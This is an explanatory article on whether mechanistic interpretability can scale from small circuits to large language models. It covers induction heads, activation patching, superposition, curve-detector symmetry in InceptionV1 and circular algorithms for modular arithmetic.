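# Scaling mechanistic interpretability from small circuits to large language models

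## The gap between understood circuits and whole models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that uses a neural network's internal numbers to try to work out which algorithms the network has learned. Engineers design a network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting program, and tests reveal its behaviour only on the inputs tried. Researchers who worry about AI safety would like to read the program, as a code reviewer would, and catch faults that nobody thought to test for.

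By 2021, researchers had worked out in detail how small pieces of neural networks function. The largest of these pieces contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models contained hundreds of billions. Much of the field's work since then is relevant to whether its methods can scale to models of that size.

### Parameters, features and circuits

The learned numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. A simple network has layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before helping to start the AI company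 Anthropic, compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a complex program. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, he set the goal of translating those instructions into algorithms that people can follow.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image classifier called InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The network sometimes represents a feature with a single neuron and sometimes with a direction, which is a particular mixture of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

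Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running state that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from some token positions to others. Between the attention layers sit multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which work on each position separately; a transformer's neurons are the units in the middle of these MLP layers. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the state after *n* layers is a plain sum:

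x = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here x₀ is the token's initial vector, and a and m are the vectors that each layer's attention heads and MLP added. Because the model sums these vectors, researchers can ask what any one component contributed.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found a circuit of two attention heads in very small transformers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as "Durs" followed by "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared again. A head in the first layer has copied into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of the earlier "ley" holds a record of "Durs". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to that position because its record matches the current token, and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The circuit works even on repeated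 strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English is no help. Induction heads also matter in larger models. The experiments in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse, but removing the same number of other heads did little damage.

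### Finding what matters, and why neurons mislead

Activation patching is a finer test than zeroing a component. The researcher replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input and measures the effect on the output. The technique is also called causal tracing, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one of them pasted in at the same layer and position. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change, but if it stays at Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else. Repeating the swap across layers and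 positions maps where the model holds the fact. The map depends partly on the researcher's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the output can lead to different interpretations.

Knowing that a component matters is only useful if someone can tell what it represents, and many neurons respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Olah gives the example of an auditor looking for bias. A "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a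 "doctor" neuron would be fairly damning. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what the auditor should conclude.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An *n*-dimensional space has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. InceptionV1 appears to use superposition. One of its neurons detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads that car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together, so the network doesn't need a separate car neuron in that layer. In 2026, researchers still disagreed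 about how far this explanation holds for language models.

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, may be able to separate features that overlap in a model's neurons. It learns a long list of candidate directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. A direction that picks out one recognisable thing is a feature that researchers can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in this way, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the computation. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would still need to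 explain the circuits between them.

### Two million circuits

In 2021, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, told Olah that researchers could take small circuits apart with enough patience, but that a modern language model would contain too many for Olah, even with a whole team, to get through any meaningful fraction of them. Olah called this "a very reasonable concern" and the main downside of the circuits approach. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. It detects curves in InceptionV1, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues understood it well enough to build a working imitation with weights they set by hand (*Curve Circuits*, 2021).

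Take 100 billion parameters, the bottom of the range Olah had in mind for language models:

10¹¹ ÷ (5 × 10⁴) = 2 × 10⁶

That is two million circuits the size of the largest one anyone had finished analyzing. A trillion-parameter model would have twenty million.

The division assumes, among other things, that each parameter belongs to exactly one circuit. Superposition makes that doubtful, since neurons that do several jobs contribute their weights to several circuits. Even the induction circuit is more complicated than the standard two-head account. In the small model that *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines, three different first-layer heads feed the induction heads, and any one of the three is enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. If circuits share parts like this, a model could contain many more circuits than its parameter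 count suggests, and researchers could not always study one in isolation.

The calculation also uses the same amount of work for every circuit. The curve circuit took relatively little work for its size because it consists largely of rotated copies of the same detectors, which cut the work about 50-fold. A circuit of 50,000 parameters without this symmetry would presumably take much longer. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis, partly because they had had far less success understanding them, and full-sized language models have an MLP in every layer. However, Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a hypothesis they call universality. If they are right, the thousandth circuit should take less work than the first, and some of the work on one model would carry over to the next. They described their evidence in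 2020 as anecdotal, and it came from a few low-level features in vision models.

Explaining two million curve circuits would probably not be enough to understand the model. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but work by Elhage and colleagues on tiny transformers gives some reason for doubt. They rewrote a one-layer model as a set of tables, which left no algorithmic mystery but far too much material for anyone to hold in mind. They compare this to knowing how to query a large database. Larger models add another difficulty, because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to trace, and this would include most of what a safety auditor cares about.

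### Ways out

The total effort of explaining a model is roughly the number of distinct things to explain, times the effort needed to explain each one, times the share of the model that people need explained. A solution to the scaling problem has to reduce at least one of these while preserving faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the full model does.

Olah was optimistic in 2021 and named several remedies, with varying confidence. The simplest was to keep analyzing models by hand and hope that bigger ones are easier to understand. On this view, a weak network lacks the capacity to form the right abstractions and mixes several things together, so features often become clearer as models improve, even though there are more of them. Each explanation would then take less work. Olah's most rigorous evidence was work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable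 as the training data became more diverse. That result is suggestive, but it concerns data diversity rather than model size. Two years later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) conceded that extensive superposition had made it much harder to find the kind of structure in language models that had been found in vision models.

Olah's other hope for the hand method was motifs, patterns of connection that recur in many circuits. Some do little to shorten the analysis, such as the common pattern in which InceptionV1 detects two cases separately, like dog heads facing left and right, and then combines them. Equivariance helps much more. It means that transforming the input transforms the network's response in a matching, predictable way. When a curve rotates, for example, the next detector in the family takes over from the last. One explanation then covers every copy, and Olah found it encouraging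 that this single motif had cut the number of things to explain by more than an order of magnitude. Dividing the two million by 50 would count that saving twice, though, because the curve circuit already benefited from it. It was an open question what would play the same role in a language model. By 2023 Olah could point to neurons that seemed to follow the template "token X in language Y", a family that varies by token and language, as the curve detectors vary by angle. Olah told Wiblin that the hand method as a whole, motifs included, was "not the thing that I would bet most on", though more plausible than people might think.

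Another remedy is to look for structure on a larger scale. Olah had seen clusters of neurons doing similar things, and regions where the weights followed a systematic pattern, and compared them to tissue in biology. With a reliable map of such structure, an auditor could study the part of a model involved in social reasoning, where manipulation might show up, and skip the part that recognises fruit. Olah's call for proposals describes a hypothetical success in which the social reasoning part is 0.1% of the model. In a model with 100 billion parameters, that would leave 100 million to study, equivalent to 2,000 circuits the size of the curve circuit. The auditor would also need grounds for believing that nothing relevant happens in the other 99.9%. Olah spoke only of hints that such structure exists, and saw the detailed study of small circuits as the way to check any larger-scale map. Some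 researchers have since dropped complete understanding as a goal, and Barez and colleagues now treat work on particular safety tasks as a separate orientation from trying to explain everything.

Wiblin suggested that if there were too few people to analyse the circuits, AI systems could be trained to do it. Olah called this "not my favorite option", though still "a good fallback". This was partly a matter of taste, since Olah liked the idea of humans doing the understanding. The more practical objection was that the proposals combined immature ideas about alignment with equally immature ideas about circuits, which left more ways for them to fail. By 2023 Olah was more favourable. Other researchers had produced a proof of concept, and Olah saw a significant chance that automation would prove very important, because a method that improves along with AI might keep pace with it. But Olah now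 also worried about whether anyone should trust one AI system to audit the safety of another, and expected that the ways around that problem would tend to make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

The last remedy is more human labour, which would not lower any of the three quantities. Olah did not think it "entirely crazy" to have a thousand people systematically audit a network if the stakes were high enough. Wiblin wondered why not 10,000 or 100,000, given how many people work on internet security or car safety. For a model of 100 billion parameters, a thousand auditors would have 2,000 circuits each and would need 38 years at one circuit a week. A hundred thousand auditors would need about five months. A week per circuit is an optimistic guess, however, because the field's founders reported spending thousands of hours on individual neurons.

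## Curve detectors in an image model: how symmetry shrinks a circuit

The 50,000-parameter circuit in InceptionV1 ends in ten neurons that detect curves, in an early layer called mixed3b. Nobody trained the network to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) recall that they expected to need a week to understand these neurons but spent months.

### What the neurons respond to

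Each neuron fires for a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and fires less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Together the ten neurons cover most orientations. Cammarata and colleagues tested this description most closely on a neuron they label 3b:379.

The researchers began by adjusting the pixels of an image to make neuron 3b:379 fire as strongly as possible. The result was a curve every time, even when they added a reward for producing different kinds of image. Many of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly contain clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have mistaken it for a clock detector.

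Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. He labelled each one as a matching curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve more than 45 degrees off. Strong activations mostly came from matching curves, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative totals. But strong activations are rare, and when each activation is weighted by its size, matching and imperfect curves supply only 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they did find faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. Their explanation is reasonable, but the neuron may still have a second function that nobody has noticed.

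Drawings let the researchers set a curve's radius and orientation exactly. The best curves raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. Straight edges at about the right angle produced a partial response, so the neuron might have been detecting orientation rather than curvature. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and rounded them off in stages, and the neuron fired more strongly at each stage. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" is a better description of the neuron's usual behaviour than of how it would respond to an image designed to fool it.

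To check that the ten neurons are versions of the same detector, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of its neighbour rose.

### How the network builds a curve

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its first layer contains edge detectors, each tuned to a particular angle. The next layers combine edges into rough lines, and then into cleaner lines and small curves. A later layer, mixed3b, combines these into full curve detectors.

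The connection from an early curve detector to a full one is a five-by-five grid of weights. A positive weight means that the full detector fires more when the early detector fires at that spot. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. A long curve is a chain of short arcs, so the full detector fires more when the early detector responds to short arcs along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

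Those negative weights probably correct a fault in the early detectors. An early detector for curves that open upwards also responds weakly to curves that open downwards, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. When a downward curve appears, the echo adds a little to the total of the upward detector in mixed3b, but the early detector for downward curves fires strongly and subtracts much more.

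This account is simplified. Olah and colleagues do not know what many of the smaller weights do. They also compute each five-by-five grid by multiplying two sets of weights and ignoring the ReLU between them.

Plausible explanations of a grid of weights are easy to invent, so Olah tested this one by writing a small Python program that built a network from it. The program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the account above without copying numbers from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* reports that these artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much like InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons worked less well with varied colours and textures.

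A harder test is to put the handmade part back into the original network. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the 2021 interview with Wiblin, Olah said researchers could do this with chunks they understood. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the hand-coded curve neurons mostly recovered the original performance. These tests are good evidence that the algorithm Olah described is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the natural circuit does nothing else, because a rare exception would hardly affect the average performance.

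### Counting the distinct connections

To describe the circuit's rotated copies, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use a definition from group theory. A function *f* is equivariant under a group of transformations if, for every transformation *g* in the group and every input *x*,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For the curve detectors, *x* is an image patch, *f(x)* is the list of ten activations, and *g* is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. The left-hand side is the list of activations for the rotated patch. The right-hand side is the list for the original patch, shifted by one place for every 36 degrees of rotation. If the detectors are exact, evenly spaced copies, the two lists are the same. Invariance is the special case in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged. For example, a circle detector is invariant to rotation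 because a rotated circle is the same circle.

The same reasoning applies to the weights. Suppose that each of two neighbouring layers has *n* curve detectors, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1 in order of orientation, and write W(j, k) for the connection from early detector *j* to late detector *k*. Rotating everything by one step turns *j* into *j* + 1 and *k* into *k* + 1. The angle between the two detectors hasn't changed, so the connection should be the same:

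W(j, k) = W(j + 1, k + 1)

The numbering wraps around, so the detector after *n* − 1 is 0. Repeating the step until the late detector is number 0 gives

W(j, k) = W((j − k) mod n, 0)

The connection therefore depends only on the difference (j − k) mod n, and that difference can take only *n* values. There are *n*² connections but only *n* distinct ones. With four detectors a quarter turn apart, a case that Olah and colleagues use as an illustration, the sixteen connections follow this pattern:

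| | Late, 0° | Late, 90° | Late, 180° | Late, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 0° | w₀ | w₃ | w₂ | w₁ |
| Early, 90° | w₁ | w₀ | w₃ | w₂ |
| Early, 180° | w₂ | w₁ | w₀ | w₃ |
| Early, 270° | w₃ | w₂ | w₁ | w₀ |

In InceptionV1, w₀ is excitatory and w₂, the connection between opposite orientations, is inhibitory. Someone who understands the first column understands the whole table.

With ten orientations in each layer, 100 connections reduce to ten. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, so 2,500 weights reduce to 250. The grid has to rotate with the detectors, but a square grid fits exactly onto itself only after a quarter turn, so the match after a 36-degree rotation is only approximate.

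That is a tenfold saving, and Olah reported a 50-fold one. Adding layers doesn't close the gap. A third layer of ten detectors would bring the total to 200 connections, 20 of them distinct, so the ratio would still be ten. In general, the saving cannot exceed the number of transformations in the group. In the interview, Olah attributed the 50-fold figure to symmetric features in several successive layers but did not break it down further. He agreed when Wiblin described the idea as recognising the same thing in many colours and rotations, and some of the detectors that feed the network's line detectors vary in hue as well as angle. Colour is therefore a likely source of the rest of the saving. Ten rotations combined with five hues would make a group of 50. Mirror images may also contribute. An arc is its own mirror image, so a turn to the left should need the same connection, reflected, as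 an equal turn to the right, which would cut the ten distinct connections to six.

However the 50 arises, it means that the researchers had only about 1,000 independent numbers to explain. If a language model with 100 billion parameters had no comparable symmetry, the same amount of work would cover about 1,000 parameters at a time:

10¹¹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁸

That would leave 100 million pieces to explain, because the earlier estimate of two million already assumed the 50-fold saving.

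Convolution reduces the number of distinct neurons even more than rotational symmetry does, and the parameter count already reflects that reduction. Because InceptionV1 uses the same weights at every position, researchers need to study each detector only once. Olah told Wiblin that a comparable biological network might have 10,000 times as many distinct neurons. Engineers built this symmetry into the model, whereas the rotated copies appeared during training.

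### Other symmetries

Olah and colleagues found that most features in the early layers come in families related by rotation, scale, hue or a combination of these. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes an unexpected family of fifteen neurons, in the layer before mixed3b, that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Neurons in another family respond to one hue in the centre of their field of view and the opposite hue around it, and different members cover different hues. These neurons appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

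Symmetries can overlap, which makes them easy to miscount. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Shifting both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, and so does rotating the detector by 180 degrees. Multiplying the number of hues by the number of orientations would therefore count every detector in this family twice.

Families also connect to neurons that have no orientation. For example, curve detectors at every angle feed a circle detector, each through a rotated version of the same grid. This again gives a tenfold reduction, from ten connections to one. The same arrangement builds small circles from small curves and large circles from large ones.

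To test whether they had understood these families, Olah and colleagues trained a new image model in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation. If the natural families were real, similar ones should appear when the architecture imposed the symmetry, and they did. The new model had detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bends and the direction of fur, all of which also exist in InceptionV1. This was a single untuned model with very poor accuracy, and the researchers judged the resemblance by eye. But the similar families might not have appeared, so the result is more persuasive than another example from the original network. The researchers hoped that a better version of this architecture might make early vision ten times simpler to study.

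In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer than left-right mirror images. The best-known example of mirroring is the circuit for dog heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the two and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The separate pathways affect the network's answers. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

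Unions save little work, because researchers still have to find out how the network detects each case. The dog-head circuit is easier than most because its two cases are mirror images, but even that symmetry can at best halve the work.

### Where the symmetry runs out

Finding a family takes a lot of work, and Olah and colleagues describe examining neurons one at a time. They also warn that the copies are not exact. One member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a researcher will miss by studying another member and assuming that the rest match. This is a problem for safety work, because an auditor looking for hidden faults needs to find such exceptions.

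Some members of the curve family seemed to be missing. The ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues noticed that other neurons, which each respond to curves at two quite different angles, help fill the gaps. These "double curve" neurons looked like a case of superposition.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, reexamined the network with sparse autoencoders. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and another double-curve feature. When Gorton strengthened the penalty that makes an autoencoder use fewer features at a time, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew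 stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature was mostly a product of the method.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and bases it on selected examples, so it does not show that the family is complete. Mixed3b has several branches with different grid sizes, and Gorton first trained the autoencoder only on the five-by-five branch, where most of the curve detection happens. Later tests showed that many features spread across branches. An autoencoder that covers one branch cannot recover all of these, so more features are probably still hidden.

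The reduction from *n*² to *n* assumes that moving one place along the list always means the same angle of rotation, which is only roughly true because some detectors are missing. The directions that Gorton found fit this assumption better, so the symmetry probably belongs more to the network's features than to its individual neurons. Researchers may therefore have to deal with superposition before they can get the full reduction, even in the circuit that people had studied most closely.

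Symmetry also helps least in the later layers, which are the hardest part of the network to understand. A family with ten rotations can cut the number of connections tenfold, while a mirrored pair can only halve it. Later layers do contain looser families, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, or human and dog versions of the same feature. But no fixed operation turns a human into a dog the way a rotation turns one curve into another, so it is harder to predict one member's weights from another's.

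### When the layers must share a network's symmetry

Researchers found these families by looking for them, without a theory of when they should appear. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) supplies part of such a theory. It proves that if a network is equivariant from end to end and its weights satisfy a condition called identifiability, then each layer is also equivariant.

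Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, does not change the network's output. With some activation functions, neither does flipping a neuron's sign and compensating in the next layer. A network's weights are identifiable if changes like these are the only way to get another set of weights that computes the same function. The theorem needs only a weaker form of identifiability, which allows for idle and duplicate neurons.

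The proof is easiest to follow for a network that always gives an image and its mirror image the same label. Flipping every grid of weights in the first layer from left to right has the same effect as flipping the input, so the network still computes the same function. By identifiability, the original and flipped weights can then differ only by a rearrangement of the hidden neurons. So flipping the image must rearrange the first layer's neurons, and the same argument extends this to the remaining layers. If flipping the image also transforms the output, as it does when a network draws an outline around an object, adjusting the last layer compensates for the change.

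Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the result with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, with an added penalty for treating mirrored images differently. In the first layer of some networks, they used the activation function tanh, for which mathematicians have proved identifiability. Many first-layer filters in those networks were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed. In another network, two of the eight attention heads swapped roles when the researchers flipped the image.

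The theorem does not cover InceptionV1, because identifiability is an open problem for deep ReLU networks. The difficulty is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a signal through unchanged, which allows extra sets of weights that compute the same function. The same identity holds for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. In the CIFAR10 networks that used GELU, many filters came in such pairs, particularly when the task was to reproduce the input image.

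InceptionV1 probably doesn't meet the other condition either, at least for rotation. Photographs have a right way up, so a good classifier has little need to treat every rotation alike, and something else must explain the rotated families in InceptionV1's early layers. Left-right symmetry is more likely to meet the condition, since a dog should get the same label whether it faces left or right. That may be why mirrored pairs persist into later layers than rotated families do.

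The theorem is harder to apply to transformers. Shahverdi and colleagues leave out skip connections, the additions that make up a transformer's residual stream. Identifiability is also unproved for deep networks with the standard form of attention. The theorem assumes exact symmetry, while trained networks usually have only approximate symmetry.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee less to explain. It doesn't determine how each layer's neurons rearrange, and they may all stay in place. If every neuron in a layer is its own mirror image, the layer is symmetric but contains no copies for a researcher to skip.

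## Modular arithmetic and cyclic concepts: symmetry outside vision

A curve can appear at any angle in a photograph, so rotated copies of one detector can be useful in an image model. Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation. The clearest examples outside vision come from tasks with built-in symmetry, and one of the simplest is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

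### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Counting restarts from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Based on its published dimensions, the network has about 226,000 parameters, more than four times as many as the curve circuit. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but thousands of training steps later it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

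The algorithm behind the correct answers treats each number as a position on a circle:

1. The embedding turns the first number, *a*, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the second, *b*, into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and it sets how far round the circle each unit goes.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values using two trigonometric identities:

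 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute a score proportional to

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

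The numbers are easier to follow modulo 7. Take a = 5 and b = 4, which sum to 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The second step gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of a point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores at three frequencies are:

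| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but the margin is only 0.38. Modulo 113, the margin would be about 0.0015, because some wrong answer is always 1/113 of a turn from the right one. Each frequency puts different wrong answers close to the right one, so adding several frequencies widens the margin.

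The scores depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. Raising *c* and either *a* or *b* by one leaves them unchanged, so an explanation of one pair of inputs covers all 12,769. Over all pairs and candidate answers the network produces about 1.4 million scores, but in the ideal algorithm these take at most 57 different values. This reduction is much larger than the one for curve detectors, where a single rotation reduced *n*² connections to *n*.

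The real network closely matches the ideal one. The cosine formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas without changing accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so what was removed was mostly noise.

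*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for weights that solve the task in a simpler architecture. But networks do not all solve this task the same way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that some transformers learn a different circular algorithm, nicknamed "Pizza", instead of the "Clock" algorithm above. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and they expect larger models to need automated methods.

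### Rival explanations of the same network

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether one explanation would cover other groups too. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must predict the result of doing one after the other.

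The proposed algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element *a* so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate *c*, it then multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix that undoes *c*, and adds up the diagonal entries to get a score. If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circular algorithm is a special case.

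Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups and concluded that every network used this algorithm. However, a group usually has several representations, and networks with the same architecture and training data learned different ones. The team calls this weak universality. Weak universality would save less work than Olah's original hypothesis, because researchers could reuse the general theory but would still have to inspect each network to find which representations it had learned.

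In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task but found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a reordering is even or odd. Instead, they found neurons that sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the fifth place. Each neuron adds one number for the first input and another for the second. The two numbers cancel when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset, so if the neuron fires, the answer lies outside that coset. Together, enough of these neurons rule out every answer but one.

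Both teams had causal evidence. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the product of the main matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from about two millionths to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero totals, but ReLU turns negative totals into zero. They therefore predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would lower the loss, even though the network never trained with it. The loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They also showed that neurons organised by cosets would produce many of the patterns that had looked like matrices.

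Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues never explained how ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, and the coset account is compatible with many sets of weights, including some that would perform badly. In the new account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and the network has neurons for each pair of vectors in the set. This explains both the matrix patterns and the cosets.

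Wu and colleagues then set a stricter test. If an explanation is good, a computer program should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Because of symmetry, an ideal network of the kind they describe behaves the same way on every pair, so the program can check it with a single run and then calculate how far the real network could differ from it. Among 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45. It could guarantee nothing for roughly half, and many of those turned out to depart from the proposed structure. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues accept that this could be partly due to how they turned it into a proof.

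They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass several causal tests and still be wrong. This happened in a network with one hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians understand completely, with every possible input available. Researchers have none of these advantages with a language model, so they should be more cautious about a neat pattern there, even when ablations support it.

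### Circles and curves in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar shapes in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle and another did the same for the months. The researchers then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

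The causal test moved the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. The circle therefore holds nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition rather than moving around this circle as the small transformers do. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they patched the relevant part of the activation from month problems into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

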